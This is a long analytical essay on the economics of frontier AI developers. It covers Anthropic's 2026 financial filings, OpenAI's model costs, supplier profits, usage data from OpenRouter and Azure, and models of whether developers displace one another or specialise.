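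Customers can save 40% in several ways. For example, if the price per token falls by 20% and the new model needs 25% fewer tokens, a task that cost $1 costs 60 cents. Suppose Anthropic used to keep 85 cents of that dollar after serving costs. To keep the same 85% margin, it has to cut the serving cost from 15 cents to 9, and it then earns 51 cents. That is 40% less per task, so Anthropic needs two thirds more tasks to earn as much as before. Customers would buy that many more if their elasticity of demand were one, meaning their total spending stayed the same.

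"Price war" is a slightly misleading name for what happened. Rivals may have forced developers to cut prices, but developers could afford much of the cut because answers had become cheaper to produce.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. These are the first detailed public accounts of a company whose main business is developing frontier models.

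Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its computing and infrastructure costs were equal to 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Revenue in those six months exceeded the company's most optimistic plan for the whole of 2026, which The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported as $15.2 billion.

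The quarterly figures below come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
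| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. It had run out of computing power for its customers and bought $5 billion worth on short contracts, at much higher prices than in its usual multi-year agreements. A 12% discount on this extra computing would have eliminated the loss. Part of what customers paid therefore went to companies with spare servers to rent.

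The adjusted figure for the same quarter is a profit of $2.5 billion, which leaves out about $3 billion of costs. Two thirds of those costs were a charge for matching donations to charity, and most of the rest was pay in shares. Neither took cash out of the company during the quarter, so the adjusted figure is useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills. It is less useful for judging what shareholders keep, because each new share leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company, and Anthropic would have to pay its researchers more cash if it stopped giving them shares.

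Anthropic's reported net loss grew as investors valued the company more highly, and it has very little to do with selling AI. Anthropic borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares it can claim rise in value to $3 billion, accounting rules make the company record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing. Losses from this and similar changes in value made up $94.3 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). About $21.9 billion of it came in the third quarter.

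### What customers pay towards development

Operating profit is also a poor measure of value captured, because it subtracts the cost of developing the next models. If Anthropic stopped all research tomorrow, its operating profit would jump even though customers paid no more than before. Measuring value captured therefore requires adding development costs back to operating profit.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware, which leaves 85% of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) puts sales, marketing and partnership costs at another $3.2 billion. So:

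value captured before development = 16.3 − 2.4 − 3.2 = $10.7 billion

The operating loss for the half-year was $0.7 billion, so development and administration must have cost about $11.4 billion. The revenue left after the costs of serving customers and selling to them covered about 94% of that. A year earlier, revenue barely exceeded those costs, leaving almost nothing for research.

Most of the sales costs went to partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion, and its payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion. If all of that went to the three cloud companies, they kept roughly a third of what their customers paid for Claude. A share that large greatly reduces c in Peterson's formula for how spending on AI reaches the companies that make it.

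The 85% margin is uncertain because Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for customers and research, and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If another $1 billion of the computing it counts as research had actually served customers, the margin would be 79%. A shortage of computing also supports Anthropic's prices, and therefore its margin, because customers wanted more than it had.

The margin is still high for a product that competes with much cheaper models. The earlier formula for what a leader can charge implies that customers either see much more value in Claude than in the alternatives or find it hard to switch. For now, Claude's gross margin looks more comparable to those of business software companies than to those of airlines.

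But Anthropic can't take the $10.7 billion out of the business, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. If it cut research to increase its profit, its revenue would soon fall.

### Why investors still matter

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Revenue covered 36% of these expenses, and investors had to cover the rest. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue covered 96%. But many of the models customers were paying for existed only because investors had financed the research before it earned anything.

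Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised more recently. By the end of September it had raised $141.1 billion since it was founded and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, interest on this money exceeded $1 billion in the first half of the year, which was more than the operating loss. Over the same six months, the business brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, after paying for buildings and equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

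In November, Anthropic sold shares in the largest stock market listing on record, though its past spending alone does not readily explain why it needed more money. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. At the pace of its one profitable quarter, Anthropic would have needed 20 years to earn $79.4 billion in operating profit, but less than four to capture that much value before development costs.

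The reason is Anthropic's contracts for computing power. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The first version of the prospectus left this total blank, so earlier press estimates varied widely. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals have no fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

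About $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. About $378 billion more is due between then and the end of 2030. That averages $116 billion a year, three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on computing. To keep computing at or below its third-quarter share of revenue, 58%, Anthropic will need revenue of about $200 billion a year.

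Whether this is alarming depends almost entirely on how fast revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If it keeps rising by 47% a quarter, it will reach $200 billion a year within three quarters. At 10% a quarter, that will take nearly three years, and many of the bills will arrive before then. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) describes the slowdown as the main open question, since it could mean that demand for products such as the programming tool Claude Code is approaching its limit. Alternatively, Anthropic may have had too few chips to grow faster.

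The bills are also much more certain than the revenue. About 80% of revenue comes from customers who pay according to use, and most of them can spend less whenever they like. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the servers. Some contracts are more flexible. For example, Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Amodei has said that the company would go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grew only fivefold.

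The value Anthropic captures now pays for nearly all of its current research, while investors' expectations let it reserve computing power for future models. With the money from the listing and a separate sale of shares to its suppliers, the company should have about $237 billion, roughly half of what it has committed to pay by the end of 2030. Suppliers would probably not reserve so much capacity for a customer with a few billion dollars of profit and no savings.

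The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the listing price, not counting shares that staff and investors can still claim. That is about 50 times the value it captures in a year before development costs, and almost all of that income goes back into research. Nobody would pay this much for the current business alone. Investors are betting that Anthropic will become several times larger and will eventually be able to keep much more of what it earns.

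Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the excess cash will last. Anthropic has begun buying its own chips and installing them in rented data centres. This should be cheaper in the long run than renting from cloud companies, but Anthropic has to pay for the chips upfront. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so its past accounts include almost none of this cost.

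### OpenAI and the cost of GPT-5

OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so its finances are much harder to judge. In March 2026 it was taking in about $2 billion a month, a rate of $24 billion a year. By autumn, some reports put its annual revenue rate at about $50 billion, while Axios put it at about $70 billion.

The reports may refer to different months or count revenue differently. Even an accurate run rate overstates what a growing company has earned. If OpenAI's revenue were $4 billion in July, $4.5 billion in August and $5 billion in September, its September run rate would be $60 billion, but it would have earned only $13.5 billion over those three months.

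OpenAI appears to have relied heavily on investors in 2025. The Information reported that the company had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of that year and spent $6.7 billion on research and development. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the following quarter to account for OpenAI's losses, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A 27% stake would imply that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter, but Microsoft's stake was changing at the time, and the loss may include accounting charges like Anthropic's.

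OpenAI has also planned for losses over a much longer period. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to lose $47 billion in 2028, when its revenue would have to be at least $100 billion, and to break even only around 2030. Anthropic's plans proved far too cautious within a year, so OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how long it thought investors would wait than of what will happen.

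Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) examined whether GPT-5 had paid for itself. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 in December. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion over those four months and spent about half of it on the computing needed to answer users. Sales, administration and staff probably cost slightly more than the roughly $3 billion that remained. In the four months before the release, OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development.

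GPT-5's price was therefore high enough to cover the cost of running it, but it didn't remain the leading model for long enough to cover the cost of developing it. At $3 billion every four months, it would have needed nearly seven months to bring in $5 billion, even without any sales or administrative costs.

These figures are estimates from press reports. Counting all $5 billion against GPT-5 probably makes its finances look worse than they were, because some of the research went into other products and some made GPT-5.2 cheaper to develop. A successful model also brings in subscribers who stay for the next one.

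An AI developer can report a loss even when each of its models is profitable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion the following year, after serving costs. If the developer spends $3 billion that year on the next model, it reports a loss of $1 billion, even though the first model earned back twice its development cost. This can continue as long as each model succeeds and investors are willing to cover the losses. But if the $3 billion model brings in only $2 billion, the developer fails to recover what it spent on that model.

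### What the suppliers earn

The companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers have so far made far more money from the boom than the developers have. Their 2025 accounts contrast sharply with Anthropic's.

| Company | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (year to January 2026) | $216 billion | $130 billion |
| TSMC | $122 billion | $62 billion |
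| Amazon Web Services | $129 billion | $46 billion |
| Google Cloud | $59 billion | $14 billion |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | −$8 billion |

Nvidia kept about 60% of its revenue as operating profit and TSMC about half, after paying for their own research. The cloud companies kept less (35% at Amazon and 24% at Google) because they have to buy the chips. These margins fit Garicano and Saa-Requejo's expectation that the surplus goes to the suppliers with the fewest competitors.

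However, the comparison exaggerates how much AI developers pay. Most customers of Amazon's cloud were using it for ordinary computing long before ChatGPT existed, and TSMC also makes the chips in phones. Cloud companies spread the cost of a chip over several years, so their profits look higher while they are expanding quickly.

A supplier's profit is also a poor measure of the value AI creates for its users. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than its revenue, so part of what its suppliers earned came from investors. If customers never pay enough for AI, the suppliers will have earned investors' money rather than a share of the value AI created.

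Some of these investors are also suppliers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and each of their stakes was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its stake, twice Anthropic's revenue that year. Amazon recorded the rise in Anthropic's valuation as a profit, while Anthropic recorded it as a loss.

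AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. That would pay for more than a third of Anthropic's computing bills due over the following year, and much of the money will go back to the same companies.

Chip suppliers also take on some of the risk. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, which gets the chips without borrowing the money itself. The chip designer Broadcom backs most of the debt, so it may have to repay the lenders if Anthropic can't pay the rent. A second arrangement is worth $63 billion.

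## Whether AI developers displace one another or specialise

Anthropic's customers pay for nearly all of its current research, but most could send their next request to another developer. Whether they switch when a rival releases a better model depends on how similar the two models seem to them. Two products differ *horizontally* if, at the same price, some buyers would choose one and some the other, as with tea and coffee. They differ *vertically* if everyone would choose the same one at the same price but some buyers won't pay extra for it, as with a fast train and a slow one.

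### Differences in taste and in quality

Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) describes horizontal differences using two shops on a street. Customers live all along the street and prefer a shorter walk. The street can represent any difference in taste. For AI assistants, one end might be programming and the other legal writing, with most users needing some of each.

Suppose a million users live evenly along the street, assistants A and B are at opposite ends, and serving a user costs c. Each assistant is worth t less to a user at the far end than to one next door. If the street has length 1, a user at distance x from A finds the two equally attractive when

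pA + tx = pB + t(1 − x)

A's share of the market is therefore 1/2 + (pB − pA)/(2t). If A raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more from each remaining customer but loses 1/(2t) of the market, and with each lost customer it loses a profit of pA − c. When both firms charge the same price, the gain equals the loss at a price of c + t. With a serving cost of $10 and t at $20, each firm charges $30, serves half a million users and makes a profit of $10 million a month. If t were zero, the price would fall to $10 and neither firm would make a profit.

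Now A releases a better model, worth $15 more to every user. An improvement worth d raises A's best price by d/3, lowers B's by d/3 and gives A a market share of 1/2 + d/(6t). A therefore charges $35, B charges $25, and A gets 62.5% of the users. A's monthly profit rises to $15.6 million and B's falls to $5.6 million. B keeps three quarters of its customers, and A would need an improvement worth $60, or 3t, to take them all. If users cared less about the difference between the assistants, and t were only $2, an improvement worth $6 would be enough. Displacement and specialisation are therefore matters of degree, and depend on how large improvements in quality are compared with differences in taste.

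Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) covers vertical differences, where everyone agrees which product is better but some buyers will pay more for quality. Suppose the keenest of a million users would pay $100 a month for a strong model and $40 for a weak one, a user halfway down the scale would pay half as much, and so on down to zero. If serving costs are ignored, the strong model's developer does best to charge about $33 and the weak model's developer about $7. The first gets 56% of the users and earns $18.5 million a month, while the second gets 28% and earns $1.9 million.

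If the second developer improves its model until the keenest user would pay $80 for it, competition pushes the leader's price down to $12.50 and the second developer's to $5. The second developer gains a few customers, but its profit falls to $1.6 million, and the leader's falls to $7.8 million. A follower that depends on sales revenue can therefore earn more by keeping its model somewhat worse than the leader's, but a developer that gives its model away doesn't have this reason to hold back.

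If AI developers displace one another, use of rivals' models should fall whenever a better one is released, and the same model should lead in nearly every use at any given time. If they specialise, a new model should mostly be put to new uses or replace its developer's own older model. Different models should lead in different uses, and a company with several kinds of work should buy from several developers at once.

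### What happens when a new model arrives

*Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin's early study of OpenRouter, found that new models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some launches reduced the use of competing models, while others mainly brought in new users. Many applications on OpenRouter used several models.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer and colleagues extended this work with OpenRouter data up to December 2025 and records from Microsoft's Azure. They compared daily use of the leading models in the 20 days before and after each important launch on OpenRouter.

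When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 later replaced much of Claude 3.7's use. Some customers stayed with the older model, which suggests that they saw differences the public tests didn't measure.

The launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model from Google, did not visibly reduce the use of other models. Neither did the launch of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI, although it won a huge share of the market within a week. Use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the best coding model at the time, kept growing as before. xAI had made Grok Code Fast 1 free in Roo Code, a popular coding application, which partly explains its success.

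The launch of GPT-4o on Azure in May 2024 looks more like displacement, because the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models immediately fell steeply. But nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so this was probably another case of a developer replacing its own product.

On the whole, these launches fit specialisation better than displacement, but a fast-growing market can hide a lot of displacement. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that weekly tokens tripled over 27 weeks from August 2025, growing about 4.4% a week. At that rate, a model that lost a tenth of its customers over three weeks could still end with slightly more use than it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have displaced other models in this hidden way. Its launch caused no sudden drop elsewhere, but it gained ground while use of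 DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 levelled off.

Twenty days is also a short time for a company to test a new model and rewrite its software, so the case studies mostly capture customers who can switch quickly. A developer can move its customers to a new model by withdrawing the old one, and in that case their switch looks more voluntary than it was.

### Different leaders for different uses

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into 12 categories, such as programming, translation and health. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in all of them. Late in 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the categories. Anthropic's models had led in programming from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, until Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them.

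They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Most categories scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two firms. The whole platform scored much lower than the typical category.

Specialisation makes individual categories more concentrated than the market as a whole. Suppose two developers serve two categories of equal size, and each has 90% of one and 10% of the other. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 8,200 in each category but only 5,000 for the whole market, because each developer dominates one category but has only half of total sales.

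Customers also choose models of different quality for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues scored models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models used for programming scored an average of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (making websites rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. Nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available scored more than 0.7. For most of this work, customers evidently didn't think the best model was worth its price.

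OpenRouter's customers paid only $0.16 for legal work, less than for translation, which is surprising for a field where mistakes are expensive. These customers are mostly software developers and start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of their use. Law firms that buy AI through specialised legal software may choose quite differently.

### Models come and go faster than developers

Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on token counts that OpenRouter publishes. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, obtained licensed records of what individual accounts used and paid from January 2024 to April 2026. OpenRouter handled 380 trillion tokens over that period, though the three estimate its share of worldwide use at only about 2%.

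Between the first and last weeks of the data, concentration among developers fell by 26% measured in tokens but rose by 72% measured in dollars. The rise in dollar concentration is equivalent to going from five equal-sized developers to about three. The size of this rise is uncertain because the starting point is a single week in January 2024, when OpenRouter was small.

Borri and colleagues also checked how many of the ten leading models and developers were still in the top ten some weeks later:

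| Still in the top ten by spending | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 70% | 92% |
| After 8 weeks | 50% | 87% |
| After 12 weeks | 35% | 80% |

Two thirds of the models in the leading group dropped out of it within three months, but only a fifth of the developers did. This fits the launches of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, when customers left the old model but stayed with its developer.

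A developer can stay in the top ten, though, while its size and income change considerably. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% early in 2025, before Google passed it with just over 40% around the middle of the year. xAI took a large share from both after its launch in late August.

### How spending moved from Anthropic to OpenAI

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from 2026. At the beginning of the year, about three quarters of what some 120,000 companies on OpenRouter spent on Anthropic and OpenAI went to Anthropic. By September the split was roughly even, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report.

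Over nine months, Anthropic went from selling these companies three times as much as OpenAI did to selling them about the same amount, but its sales to them may still have grown. If their combined spending on the two developers doubled, Anthropic's sales to them rose by a third while OpenAI's quadrupled. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was more than three and a half times its revenue in the first, so OpenAI probably gained mainly by winning a larger share of new spending. The comparison leaves out Google, xAI and the developers of open models.

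Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has data on 70,000 business customers. In mid-September these customers were spending more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December, but by the end of that week Anthropic was narrowly ahead again.

Both samples consist largely of companies that like to try new technology. OpenRouter's spending comes mostly from start-ups built around AI, and the service is designed to make switching easy, so its data probably exaggerates how quickly an ordinary company would switch. Ramp's customers tend to be fast-growing technology companies, some of them very large, and its data excludes individual developers. Neither sample is much help in predicting what a bank with a two-year contract through its cloud provider would do. But the two samples are quite different and both show a close race, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI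 and Anthropic serve separate markets.

Saving money was one reason customers gave for switching. In June, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models that differed in ability and cost, and then cut the price of the cheapest by 80%. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, estimated that he was spending about 20% less on OpenAI's models than he would on Anthropic's. Retool had gone back and forth between the two developers since the start of the year. David Zhu of the sales software company Reevo also wanted to save money, as well as to depend less on any one developer. He said his preference could change again.

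Retool also had a reason unrelated to price or ability for not using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic had announced that it would keep data from the model's users for 30 days, but Retool's contracts promised its customers that their data would be deleted, so Retool never used the model. This is a horizontal difference, because a customer without such contracts wouldn't care. It is also easy for a developer to remove, and Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data.

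### Seven weeks at the top

Public tests of ability also show that the lead changes quickly. The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from 41 benchmarks, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for around a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

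The leader in the earlier example earned $15 million a month. At that rate, seven weeks in the lead would bring in about $24 million, a tenth of the model's $240 million cost.

But the count overstates how often one company overtakes another. The first five entries in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All except Gemini are OpenAI models, so in two of the four changes one OpenAI model overtook another. Some leads are also too small to measure reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, with overlapping margins of error.

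Customers don't follow the index closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 won large shares of OpenRouter's traffic without ever being the most capable models. A company that switched supplier each time a different developer topped the index would have to retest its software every seven weeks, often for a gain too small for its users to notice. A developer that loses the top position may therefore lose very little business if it soon catches up.

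### One general ability, and a little "Claudiness"

If every model had the same strengths and weaknesses, models would differ only in overall quality, and developers would find it hard to specialise through the models themselves. If Claude were much better at programming and Gemini at science, each developer could keep its own customers even after the other improved its model.

Most benchmarks rank models in much the same order, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically.

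Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to AI models' test scores. This method finds the weighted average of scores that accounts for the most difference between models, then a second average, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. The first accounted for much of the difference and gave weight to nearly all the tests, so it looks like general ability. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, but weak at vision and apparently at mathematics. Claude models fitted this profile, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

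At first sight, this leaves little room for specialisation. However, Epoch AI points out that data covering several years raises these correlations, because almost any new model beats almost any old one at everything. A small example shows how much this can hide. Suppose two developers release three generations of models:

| | Programming score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1, developer A | 25 | 15 |
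| Generation 1, developer B | 15 | 25 |
| Generation 2, developer A | 45 | 35 |
| Generation 2, developer B | 35 | 45 |
| Generation 3, developer A | 65 | 55 |
| Generation 3, developer B | 55 | 65 |

Across all six models, programming and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.83. But in every generation, developer A's model is better at programming and developer B's is better at mathematics. Customers choose between models on sale at the same time, so for them the developers are specialised.

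Epoch AI's analysis suggests that developers improve their models at nearly everything at once, and that any lasting difference in what their models do best is small compared with two or three years of progress. That difference could still matter when rivals are only a few months apart. The scores barely reflect other things that affect customers' choices, such as speed, writing style and how well a model works inside a particular application.

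### Coding

Programming is the most valuable use for which there is good data, and until recently Anthropic's lead in it was large. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites industry figures from early 2026 in which Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. The 54% figure comes from press and industry reports that cited Anthropic, so it deserves some caution. The paper also cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, that Anthropic had 32% of companies' direct use of AI models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%.

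A developer that specialises in coding could be protected from competitors for several reasons. Programmers use models close to the frontier and pay well for them. Claude's strong agentic skills suit the work, and programmers may build up habits and settings around one tool. Anthropic also has a reason to keep improving at coding, since its own researchers use Claude Code.

Yet rivals have challenged Anthropic's position in coding twice in about a year: xAI in August 2025, with a cheap model that was free in some applications, and OpenAI in 2026, with the GPT-5.6 models and its coding tool Codex. Demand for Claude Code in spring 2026 was so strong that Anthropic ran short of computing power and the service often failed, which gave customers another reason to try a competitor. Coding will probably remain a distinct market in which customers pay for quality, but Anthropic no longer seems to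 dominate it.

### Consumer chat

OpenAI is strongest among people who use ChatGPT for everyday questions. In October 2025 it said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. They use AI for quite different things than Anthropic's customers do. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that only 4.2% of messages on its consumer plans were about programming. In Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from early 2025, computing and mathematical work made up more than a third of conversations with Claude.

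Similar models can attract different customers because their developers have different reputations and build different products around them. Most consumers don't compare prices per token, because they use free versions. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may also have a long history of conversations there and little reason to switch.

OpenAI's lead in chat is less secure against Google, which already reaches the same people. Google reported that monthly users of its Gemini app rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 750 million by early 2026. It can put Gemini on Android phones and next to its search results, much as it paid to make its search engine the default. ChatGPT kept growing at the same time, so Google may have found new users rather than taken OpenAI's, and many people use both. Chat is probably the most durable of these niches, but habit and distribution protect it more than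 model quality does.

### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models handled 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 13 April 2026 but received 15% of the spending, according to Borri and colleagues. This looks like a stable split between cheap and expensive models. In December 2025, *State of AI* described an equilibrium in which open models had about 30% of the tokens.

Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of traffic was 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Borri and colleagues measured it at 48% the following April. A successful launch of an open or closed model can apparently shift a fifth of the traffic within months.

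Use of closed models has grown alongside use of open ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that after the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, the four leading American developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 64% to 23%, while use of their models grew nearly fortyfold. These figures imply that use of all other models grew more than 200-fold. Much of this additional use was presumably for work that nobody would have paid a leading developer to do.

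Lisk's study suggests that price changes rarely move customers between open and closed products. Lisk estimates that a 10% rise in one product's price raises demand for each competing product in the same group by about 1.3%, and for each product in the other group by less than 0.1%. But Lisk chose the two groups in advance, so the study can't show whether another division, such as coding models against the rest, would fit better. Developers also rarely change the price of an existing model, so Lisk had to combine models into broader products to get enough price variation. Some of the resulting price changes came from customers moving between models within a product.

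The estimates also imply that a developer that raised its prices by 10% would lose less than 8% of its usage, and so would earn more. Either developers are charging too little in order to grow, or users respond to prices more strongly than Lisk's data could show.

Developers of open models often displace one another. Late in 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-model tokens. A year later, no open model had more than 25%, and MiniMax had gone from no use to substantial use in a single quarter. A developer can hardly protect its share, since customers can replace its model with the next free one. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As long as a gap of that size remains, the cheap end of the market will probably last, but with different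 models in it each year.

### Companies that use several models

A company can use models from several developers. It can send hard tasks to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap one, using its own rules or a service such as OpenRouter. If many companies do this, a developer with a better model will win only the tasks on which that model beats the others by enough to justify its price.

Suppose a company uses a billion output tokens a month. At the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, its monthly bill is $25,000. If it moves the easiest 80% of the work to MiniMax M2.5 at $1.15 per million, the bill falls to $5,920. Anthropic still receives 84% of the company's spending, but its income from the company has dropped by 80%. A developer can therefore lose most of its income from a customer while still receiving most of what that customer spends. The same difference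 in prices helps explain why open models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending.

The number of companies that divide their work in this way is disputed. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms did more than 90% of their work with one model, so they were probably trying out the others. The figure also overstates multihoming, the use of several suppliers at the same time, because it would include a firm that used two OpenAI models and no others.

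In the latest month of Borri and colleagues' data, most applications on OpenRouter used a single model. Only 36% used two or more, slightly fewer than at the beginning of 2025. Over the full period of more than two years, 70% of accounts used at least two developers, but that figure includes any account that, for example, moved from Claude to GPT and never went back. This suggests that customers switch from one model to another more often than they combine several, which favours displacement over specialisation.

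Few new customers stay for long. Of the accounts that tried Anthropic's models on OpenRouter for the first time, 12.8% were still active in the twelfth week, the highest figure among the five leading developers, compared with 6.4% for Meta. Many of these accounts probably belonged to people who were only experimenting.

Companies may have begun dividing work between models more often since the data ended in April 2026, as AI bills grew. Hindustan Times reports that companies now use a variety of models and increasingly turn to cheap Chinese ones for some tasks. The savings in the example are large enough to pay for a lot of engineering work. But a company also has to test every model it uses, check where each host stores the company's data, and repeat both steps whenever a better model comes out.

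Like Narayanan and Kapur, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* predicts that lasting value will come from products rather than plain access to models. Within eight days in the summer of 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot released models that came close to the leaders on some tests, with Meta and SpaceX charging much lower prices. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Big Technology that products played a much bigger role in Anthropic's business than a year earlier.

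The evidence on coding and chat partly supports this. ChatGPT has kept its audience while the best model changed 17 times, and Claude's customers moved from one version to the next without leaving Anthropic. But Claude Code was also a product, with a strong model and a large lead, and OpenAI's Codex still gained on it within months. Even if such a product is hard to replace, many of its users can afford to pay for a competing one and use both.

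## What each pattern implies for concentration

The number of AI developers that survive depends partly on whether they displace one another or specialise, and on how much each has to spend to stay competitive. That amount rises when rivals spend more.

### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, Sutton (2007) argued that a growing market may not make room for more firms when firms can improve their products by spending more on research or advertising. A *sunk cost* is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market, such as the cost of training a model.

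Suppose first that each developer has to spend $1 billion a year on its model and gains nothing by spending more. Customers spend $16 billion a year in total. In a standard model of competition, N equal firms each get 1/N of this revenue and keep 1/N of that as profit before development costs, because more competitors mean lower prices. Each firm therefore earns:

profit before development = total spending / N²

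Four firms each earn $1 billion, which just covers the cost of a model. If a fifth entered, all five would lose money. If the market grows to $64 billion, it can support eight firms.

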